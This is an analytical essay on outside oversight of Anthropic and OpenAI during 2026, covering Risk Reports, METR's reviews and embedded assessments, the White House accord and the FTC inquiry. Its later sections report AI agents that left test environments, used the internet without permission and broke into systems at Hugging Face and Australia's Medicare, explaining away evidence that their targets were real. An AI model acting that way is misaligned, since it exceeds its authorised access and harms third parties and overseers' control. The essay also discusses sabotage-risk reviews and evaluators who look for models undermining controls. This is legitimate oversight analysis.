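When a review is required, its terms are fairly strong. The reviewer sees everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing, and has about 30 days to comment publicly on the reasoning, the conclusions and the redactions. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic. Anthropic selects the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They should not depend entirely on AI companies for revenue, but the policy doesn't forbid Anthropic from paying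 them.

Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can demand a review of any Risk Report, or part of one, even if the two conditions are not met. This second power is the only way under the policy to get an outside review that management has neither offered nor triggered, but the review need not be made public. The Trust had not used this power by the time of the August 2026 report (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026; Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time.

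The policy also provides for a yearly third-party review of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The review does not cover whether the models are safe.

### METR's reviews

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk arguments before the policy mentioned Risk Reports. The first result was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dated 28 October. Anthropic had written a trial report, partly as practice for duties it might face later, arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text it had cut from the public version and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. Anthropic then made some edits in response to the reviews.

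The March 2026 review covered a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that the model fell below the threshold that would have required such a report, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident about this, and published the report anyway. METR (2026) reviewed the February version and a revision it received on 3 March, and released both reviews with an account of how they differed. METR used non-public evidence from Anthropic and its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete, so it had some evidence that Anthropic had not selected.

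In May METR disagreed more openly with Anthropic, over the February Risk Report's argument about automated research. Apart from the answer that Anthropic had miscounted in its staff survey, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and badly framed, and that people are known to answer such questions unreliably. It also found that Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research but had missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before that.

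METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating an important field. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. In that review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still held that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

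This is what one would hope for from an outside reviewer, and it is some evidence that METR did not simply approve what it was given. But it came more than ten weeks after the report, and by then METR's agreement rested partly on the fact that nothing had gone wrong, which is evidence a reviewer can have only after a company has released the model.

The August 2026 Risk Report received two reviews on quite different terms. In the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the danger of a model deliberately working against its developer. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. In a heading,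 Mowshowitz summarized the review as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk was low.

The veto matters even though Anthropic never used it. If a company can suppress a review, readers of a published review learn only that the company could tolerate this one, and they cannot tell how many harsher ones it would have stopped. METR usefully disclosed the veto. The policy's rules for a required review would not have allowed a veto, which shows that a voluntary review can fall well below the standard Anthropic has set for a required one. METR expected later work to be on different terms.

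### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had much better access for the next review, which appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and a large amount of other internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material mattered. METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

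That threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The policy gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace they would fit two such years into one:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

doubled pace: 9 × 9 = 81

Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, because they would still have to wait for experiments and training runs. There must also be a plausible case that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

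Anthropic's public August report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), which quotes both versions, the private report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

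The public sentence was not false, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but it left out the uncertainty about whether the models were past the threshold. The most important consequences depended on that fact. If Anthropic had concluded that the models were past it, a heavily redacted report would have needed a full external review. Without METR, the public could not have known how close the decision was. Even with METR's work, the public had to take much on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its companion study from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

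Anthropic had also redrawn the threshold shortly before. Version 3.0 had placed it where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. On 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covers, version 3.4 settled a disputed case by specifying that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough that the overall pace did not rise. Anthropic said it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself, and that this had proved difficult to define.

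In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" capable groups, but it now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts. The Next Web noted that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may significantly help such groups but do not meet the new definition.

Both changes may be improvements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes them near the beginning, so the company didn't hide them. Mowshowitz found the new research threshold acceptable, if harder to parse, but worried that the weapons threshold now covers only one route to disaster. More broadly, he objected that he can no longer take such thresholds literally. If a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold, but he thinks the developer should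 honour it even when that is burdensome. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and no outside body has to approve them.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. The statement came five days after METR's review, and METR may have influenced it, but so may the legal duty to be accurate with investors. The timing is consistent with either explanation.

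Under the 2025 policy, a finding of this kind would have had greater consequences. That version also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, with required safeguards, and still included the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Now the main consequences are the measures on Anthropic's own list and more outside review. A pause is required only if one of the two conditions in the appendix applies, and Anthropic decides whether one does.

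### Eleven months without filters

The August report also disclosed a failure that none of METR's reviews had looked for. Until April 2026, the classifiers that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that before April someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of them.

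The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Since 2024, the policy had allowed weaker filters for trusted users if access controls and monitoring compensated for them. That exception could hardly have covered people Anthropic had not vetted and was not monitoring.

Afterwards Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world danger, but that its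 discovery was evidence that other, similar problems were more likely than the company had thought.

That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a search by the company's own model and on 92 conversations that its employees read. METR's two reviews of the August report covered other sections.

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have found the gap sooner. Researchers who tested the public product would have found the filters working. The two reviews METR published during those months were about sabotage. A closer reading of the February Risk Report would not have helped, because it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Arms inspectors would call the platforms an undeclared site, meaning one the inspected party has not reported. An auditor could have found the problem by asking for a list of every way people reach the models and then trying a forbidden question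 on each, but this requires access to systems, and Anthropic's reviewers were mostly reading documents.

The contractors might have noticed, since some had the job of provoking dangerous answers and a model that never blocked anything should have looked odd to them. But the policy's channel for reporting violations is for Anthropic's staff.

A second incident on the same platforms shows that a channel for outsiders can help uncover misuse. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models beyond their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among the company's most capable and was exposed for about two weeks without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the access route had been open for several weeks.

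Anthropic did not find the classifier gap through its required reporting. It published its first Risk Report while the gap was open and rated the risk very low, a rating it has since corrected to low. On the day it introduced Risk Reports, the company also cited its biological safeguards as proof that the policy had worked.

The reporting duty probably helped make the gap public. A Risk Report must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards Anthropic has said it uses, and this was plainly one. Without a regular report to write, the company could have fixed the setting in April and said nothing. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, changed his mind because the August one revealed so much that he had not expected Anthropic to admit. Still, the public did not learn of the gap until 14 August. The policy requires an extra report between the regular ones when certain new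 models appear, but not when a safeguard fails.

### Whether the policy added outside checking or replaced it

Outside checking of Anthropic has clearly grown since 2023, partly because of the policy. Under it, Anthropic wrote arguments about risk that others could check, and it began commissioning reviews partly to prepare for its duties under the policy. The reviews found real faults, and even preparing for one was useful. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which revealed a fourth case of a model breaking into a real computer system (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

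There is no sign that the policy crowded out other checks by leading anyone to stop scrutinizing Anthropic. No regulator was inspecting its models in 2023, and the August report gave journalists and bloggers much damaging material. The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That makes Anthropic look more open than its competitors, but it doesn't show that the policy caused this openness, since a company inclined to disclose its failures might have done so without a policy.

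In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop under certain conditions. By 2026 it was mostly promising instead to explain itself and, under narrower conditions, to let someone comment. The policy attached no consequence to METR's verdict in May that a report failed to support its conclusion. Throughout this period Anthropic chose the reviewer and set the terms of access, which ranged from a single document with a veto to months of internal data with redactions.

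The company also asked Claude to review the August report. A version of the model with access to internal messages and code found one section more reassuring than the full record justified. It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not fix the first problem. No outside reviewer is known to have had such wide access, but Claude is Anthropic's own product, so its review cannot count as external verification. Anthropic writes in the policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

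The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 and may be the first for which the policy requires outside review. That depends on whether the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. Anthropic's November statement was based on models it expected to build.

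## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR based most of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports largely on material the company sent it. An embedded evaluator instead works inside the company, with access to systems and staff similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in a September 2026 essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the main passage. Amodei wanted every leading developer to give outside evaluators continuing access so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic would begin without waiting for its competitors. He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

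In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the safety lab Apollo Research explained what outsiders miss when they test only a model's final version shortly before release. By then, the model could already have done serious damage inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the danger also depends on procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place it runs. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, but the missing filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms were a procedural failure of the kind it described.

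### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should set up four layers of control. In the first, the company monitors what its models can do and how they behave. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved.

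This gives outside checking a stronger role than the Seoul commitments did. However, Mascellino describes auditors who report to the company's own board, and mentions no rule about who chooses them, what they may see or whether the public learns what they found.

Nobody enforces the accord, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as complete (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

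The 2026 accord looks more like a way to forestall legislation than any earlier AI pledge does. The 2023 pledges accompanied a push for legislation, whereas Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of alarming safety failures. But Trump had resisted new AI safety rules before anyone signed the accord, so it can't be said to have stopped a federal law; at most, it made his position easier to defend.

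### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR's most detailed work inside a company began on 12 August, before Amodei's public commitment, so the pledge did not create this access, though it may have widened it or made it harder to withdraw. Over the eleven weeks to 29 October, METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

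Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. By then six METR employees had desks and equipment in its offices and could use internal tools, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company was also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was talking to several other organisations.

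METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help to build better models could advance too fast for its own or anyone else's safeguards to keep up. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa attributes this judgement to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

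The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

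METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. This matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how much of the acceleration comes from automation.

### What a reader can check

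As in METR's November review of the August risk report, Anthropic could redact non-public information and METR could disclose the redactions. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. That was an improvement on the terms of METR's first review of the August report.

METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

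Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis, see how much the estimate changes under different assumptions, and test the models Anthropic has released. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models are also consistent with a one-time jump in Anthropic's progress, with its Mythos model, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The case for a lasting acceleration is much stronger when the scores of unreleased models are included, but nobody outside the company can test those models independently.

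Readers must take more on trust about whether research will keep speeding up. It might slow down when it runs short of something that AI cannot supply, such as computing power. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He thinks METR was hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

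Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. The assessment was about the speed of research, so most of the evidence of danger was also material a competitor would want in order to catch up, and publishing it might have sped up the race. But a company would also want to hide this material for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. An assessment of how well Anthropic's filters work, for example, would raise less of a conflict, although some of its details could help people get around the filters.

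The partial, voluntary assessment increased demand for a compulsory one in at least one case, contrary to the crowding-out theory. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment and accepted the redactions as a condition of it, then urged Congress to subpoena the company and read the full version.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's proposal on 12 September by promising that his company would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that, between them, the four would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment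 of its models.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is fairly broad. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) divides the work into four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. However, the access is "scoped", so the parties have agreed in advance on what the evaluators may examine.

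Transluce has a smaller task. It will spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the aim as finding out how well these tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted). This is useful because many of a company's safety claims depend on the quality of its tests. But the review covers only one part of OpenAI's work, and six weeks falls short of the continuing access that Amodei had described.

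NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached the same conclusion, though he thought OpenAI had picked credible partners and deserved some credit for doing this voluntarily.

Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He finds the claim about the accord plausible. If he is right, the accord has already had a perverse effect, because it gave OpenAI a respectable way to meet a lower standard by granting an external evaluator limited access. This would be a small case of one pledge crowding out another, though OpenAI could still disprove it by expanding the programme. Mowshowitz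 hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller arrangement.

OpenAI has set up a publication protocol that includes "responsible disclosure periods". The phrase comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw normally gives the owner time to fix it before telling the public. Such a delay is reasonable for a flaw that someone could exploit, but harder to justify for an unflattering conclusion about the company's own conduct.

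The evaluators did secure one important protection. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". METR had a similar right at Anthropic. These agreements let an evaluator tell readers that something was withheld, even if it cannot tell them what it was.

### How the arrangements compare with an audit

Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, so it is fair to judge their new work by its standards. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

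Auditors at the first level depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice at the time and recommended it as the minimum for all developers of the most capable AI. Auditors at the second level see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole organisation. This was the near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only a fourth-level auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

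METR's access at Anthropic was close to what the second level calls for. Mowshowitz quotes METR as describing the access as unprecedented and saying it covered metrics from several stages of training, the computing power devoted to each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors a company's governance records and access to the inner workings of its models, but METR lists neither. METR also relied on figures that Anthropic had produced. It could look for inconsistencies and question staff, but eleven weeks of such checks would not necessarily expose a determined deception.

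The assessment falls further short on scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how the company makes safety decisions, as well as deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction. METR asked one very important question about one kind of risk, but an evaluator studying the pace of research has no particular reason to notice that a contractor platform is missing its filters. Transluce's pilot is narrower still. Apollo's covers several stages of development but concentrates on models that resist control.

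To keep auditors independent, the proposal requires disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and METR refuses payment, which removes the most familiar conflict. But the two companies still chose their own evaluators and agreed separate terms with them, so a company that disliked an evaluator's findings could choose another one next time.

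Redaction alone does not put these arrangements below the standard. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may get only a summary or an edited version, provided that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. Under the White House accord, the auditors report to a committee of the board, but regulators gain no right to read their reports.

Under the proposal, auditors would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when any of them stopped being true. This is especially relevant to METR's estimate, because a measurement of how fast Anthropic was moving in October 2026 will not stay current for long if the company is working at twice its old pace.

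### Whether embedding displaces real oversight

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers embedded evaluation worse than useless as a check on Anthropic. Gyges argues that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client, such as having lived with or dated the people under audit, would generally have to step aside.

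Gyges argues that METR is so implausible as a serious check that offering it as one looks like an attempt to evade oversight and sabotage efforts to establish it. Gyges allows that Amodei may instead have sincerely believed METR could do for Anthropic what a government supervisor does for a bank, but argues that in that case something had gone badly wrong in forming the policy.

The point about authority is the strongest of these. A bank cannot make its supervisors leave when it dislikes their questions, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore omits the authority that makes banking supervision work. Anthropic's October statement did not address this either. It said that evaluators should have expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic wanted deep access to let evaluators understand its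 systems nearly as well as its own staff do, because it could not safely publish everything the public would need to hold it accountable. All of this concerns whether the evaluator is competent and honest, and does not give it a right to stay. An organisation that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, also depends on the company to do its work, even if it takes no money.

The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it has not held up as well. In May METR had already said publicly that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion about automated research. In November, after Gyges wrote, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was unlikely to welcome, with a prominent notice that most of the best evidence was missing. Social ties might still have softened a judgement, and nobody outside could detect that. METR has in the past declined to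 describe itself as an auditor or a source of meaningful oversight, and the stronger claims for its role have come from Amodei.

To show displacement, one would also need to identify what oversight the evaluators replaced. The federal government had no plan to put inspectors inside Anthropic, and Trump was telling companies to police themselves. California's December 2026 bill on independently verified safety reports came after both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced embedded evaluators, which suggests that the evaluators had not satisfied everyone. Gyges has described a real danger that a future official will cite METR's evaluators at Anthropic as a reason not to send inspectors, but there is not yet a clear case of this happening.

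### Whether there is anything to audit

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, supports outside evaluators but argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of verifying and auditing companies was premature. An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to test it. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure that risk. A model may do well on alignment tests only because training has taught it to pass them.

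She therefore wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists than auditors. They should form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could interpret the evidence themselves.

Cotra expects that publishing the evidence would let competitors learn in detail how a safety method works and try it themselves, which is difficult to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who would also suffer in a catastrophe but have much less to gain from faster progress, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators' work, since they cannot tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one if they see only the verdict.

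By this test, METR's November assessment was at best a partial success. Cotra had acknowledged that redactions would make full transparency impossible, and that METR's earlier investigation of an incident at OpenAI had published its methods but not its prompts or code. But she believed a careful reader could interpret that investigation's findings about as well as she could. The same is not true of the November assessment, because its most informative evidence is mostly hidden.

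Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and require an expert to interpret. In their view, the public needs independent experts who can see those details and report a conclusion, much as investors rely on financial auditors without reading a company's ledgers.

The two arguments apply to different kinds of claim, so they conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic says that its filters block dangerous biological requests. An embedded evaluator could check today whether those filters are running on every route to the model, and readers could reasonably accept a one-line answer. Financial auditors can give a verdict on a company's accounts because accountants have agreed what the accounts should contain. There is no such agreement about what would show that a model is safe, so for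 now an evaluator's verdict on whether catastrophic risk is low is an expert opinion, and readers need to see the evidence to know how much weight to give it.

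## Regulators, press and rivals after the AI agent incidents of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators who now work inside their offices. The behaviour of uninvited outsiders when something goes wrong is a harder test of whether safety pledges protect a company from scrutiny. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had left test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. If pledges make outsiders complacent, regulators, reporters and rivals might have accepted the companies' assurances and moved on.

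### Who noticed first

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, raised the first alarm on 16 July, when it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not yet know which model was responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. The break-in took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. It connected that activity to the break-in the next day and told Hugging Face. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models were behind the attack.

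Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI waited five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm its role. According to OpenAI's chronology, the company needed four of those days to realise it was involved, so "waited" is a little harsh. More seriously, the chronology shows that OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June an alert led staff to more suspicious behaviour during a test, and they decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had seriously compromised an internal system. OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, one day before the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in began. Nobody outside could have acted on these warnings, because OpenAI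 did not publish them until afterwards. It concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

The incidents at Anthropic might have stayed hidden much longer without OpenAI's announcement, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour. It started on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, the earliest dating from April. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two victims that it had managed to reach had noticed nothing, so it could probably have concealed the incidents and deserves credit for publishing them. However, calling the review "proactive" was generous, because Anthropic began it in response to OpenAI's announcement.

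In early August, the British government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own evaluations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. Agents powered by OpenAI's models also acted without authorisation in the same evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

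The Australian government fared worst. In June OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer, but did not reach individual medical records. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face incident, but did not notify Medicare until 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had only emailed a generic government inbox. OpenAI apologised six days later, explaining that it had wanted to give a full account. The company used its own criterion to decide which intrusions to disclose to governments, and said that access to a fourth Australian body's site had not been serious enough to meet it.

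Both companies' first accounts were too favourable. On 28 July OpenAI said it was finding a "small number" of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials. By 25 September it was disclosing dozens of incidents involving third parties (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). On 30 July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, when it also had the British case to explain, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

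These revisions don't prove bad faith, because both investigations were unfinished. But anyone who relied only on the first statement would have misunderstood what happened.

### What regulators demanded

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House accord and promised to police themselves. The next day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for consumer protection and competition, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over the potential risks of their products (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

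On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its share offering to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

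Unlike METR's reviews, a subpoena does not require the company's consent, so the FTC's inquiry is the nearest thing to compulsory external verification that American developers have faced over these incidents. But the inquiry came after the damage, and the public may never see most of the documents.

The subpoenas also hint at how the FTC regards the companies' promises. The agency requested marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards, and it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised protections it did not apply, its marketing could be used as evidence against it. But Curi does not report that the FTC asked about any particular pledge or safety framework, so this is an inference from the kinds of document it requested.

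On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. They are treating assurances of safety as possible deception, although the case concerns a consumer product and not the agents or the company's safety framework.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, distrusts the industry's talk of safety for another reason. According to Walker, Ferguson believes AI companies are trying to frighten Americans into supporting regulations that would form a "moat" against smaller competitors. A pledge is unlikely to reassure an official who thinks safety warnings are a business strategy. His view also makes the inquiry harder to interpret, because the agency might have pursued these companies for reasons unrelated to what their agents did. Anthropic had warned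 investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the administration's focus on the company appears to confirm this.

According to Walker, the FTC's inquiry was already under way when OpenAI made its July disclosure, and nobody at the agency could have read about the incidents before then. If so, the incidents cannot have caused the inquiry, though they presumably shaped what the FTC asked for.

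At first, the White House was more reassured by promises. Less than two weeks after the accord, though, a federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs announced that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. METR's president testified at a Senate hearing, which let senators question an outside evaluator but gave no one the right to inspect a company.

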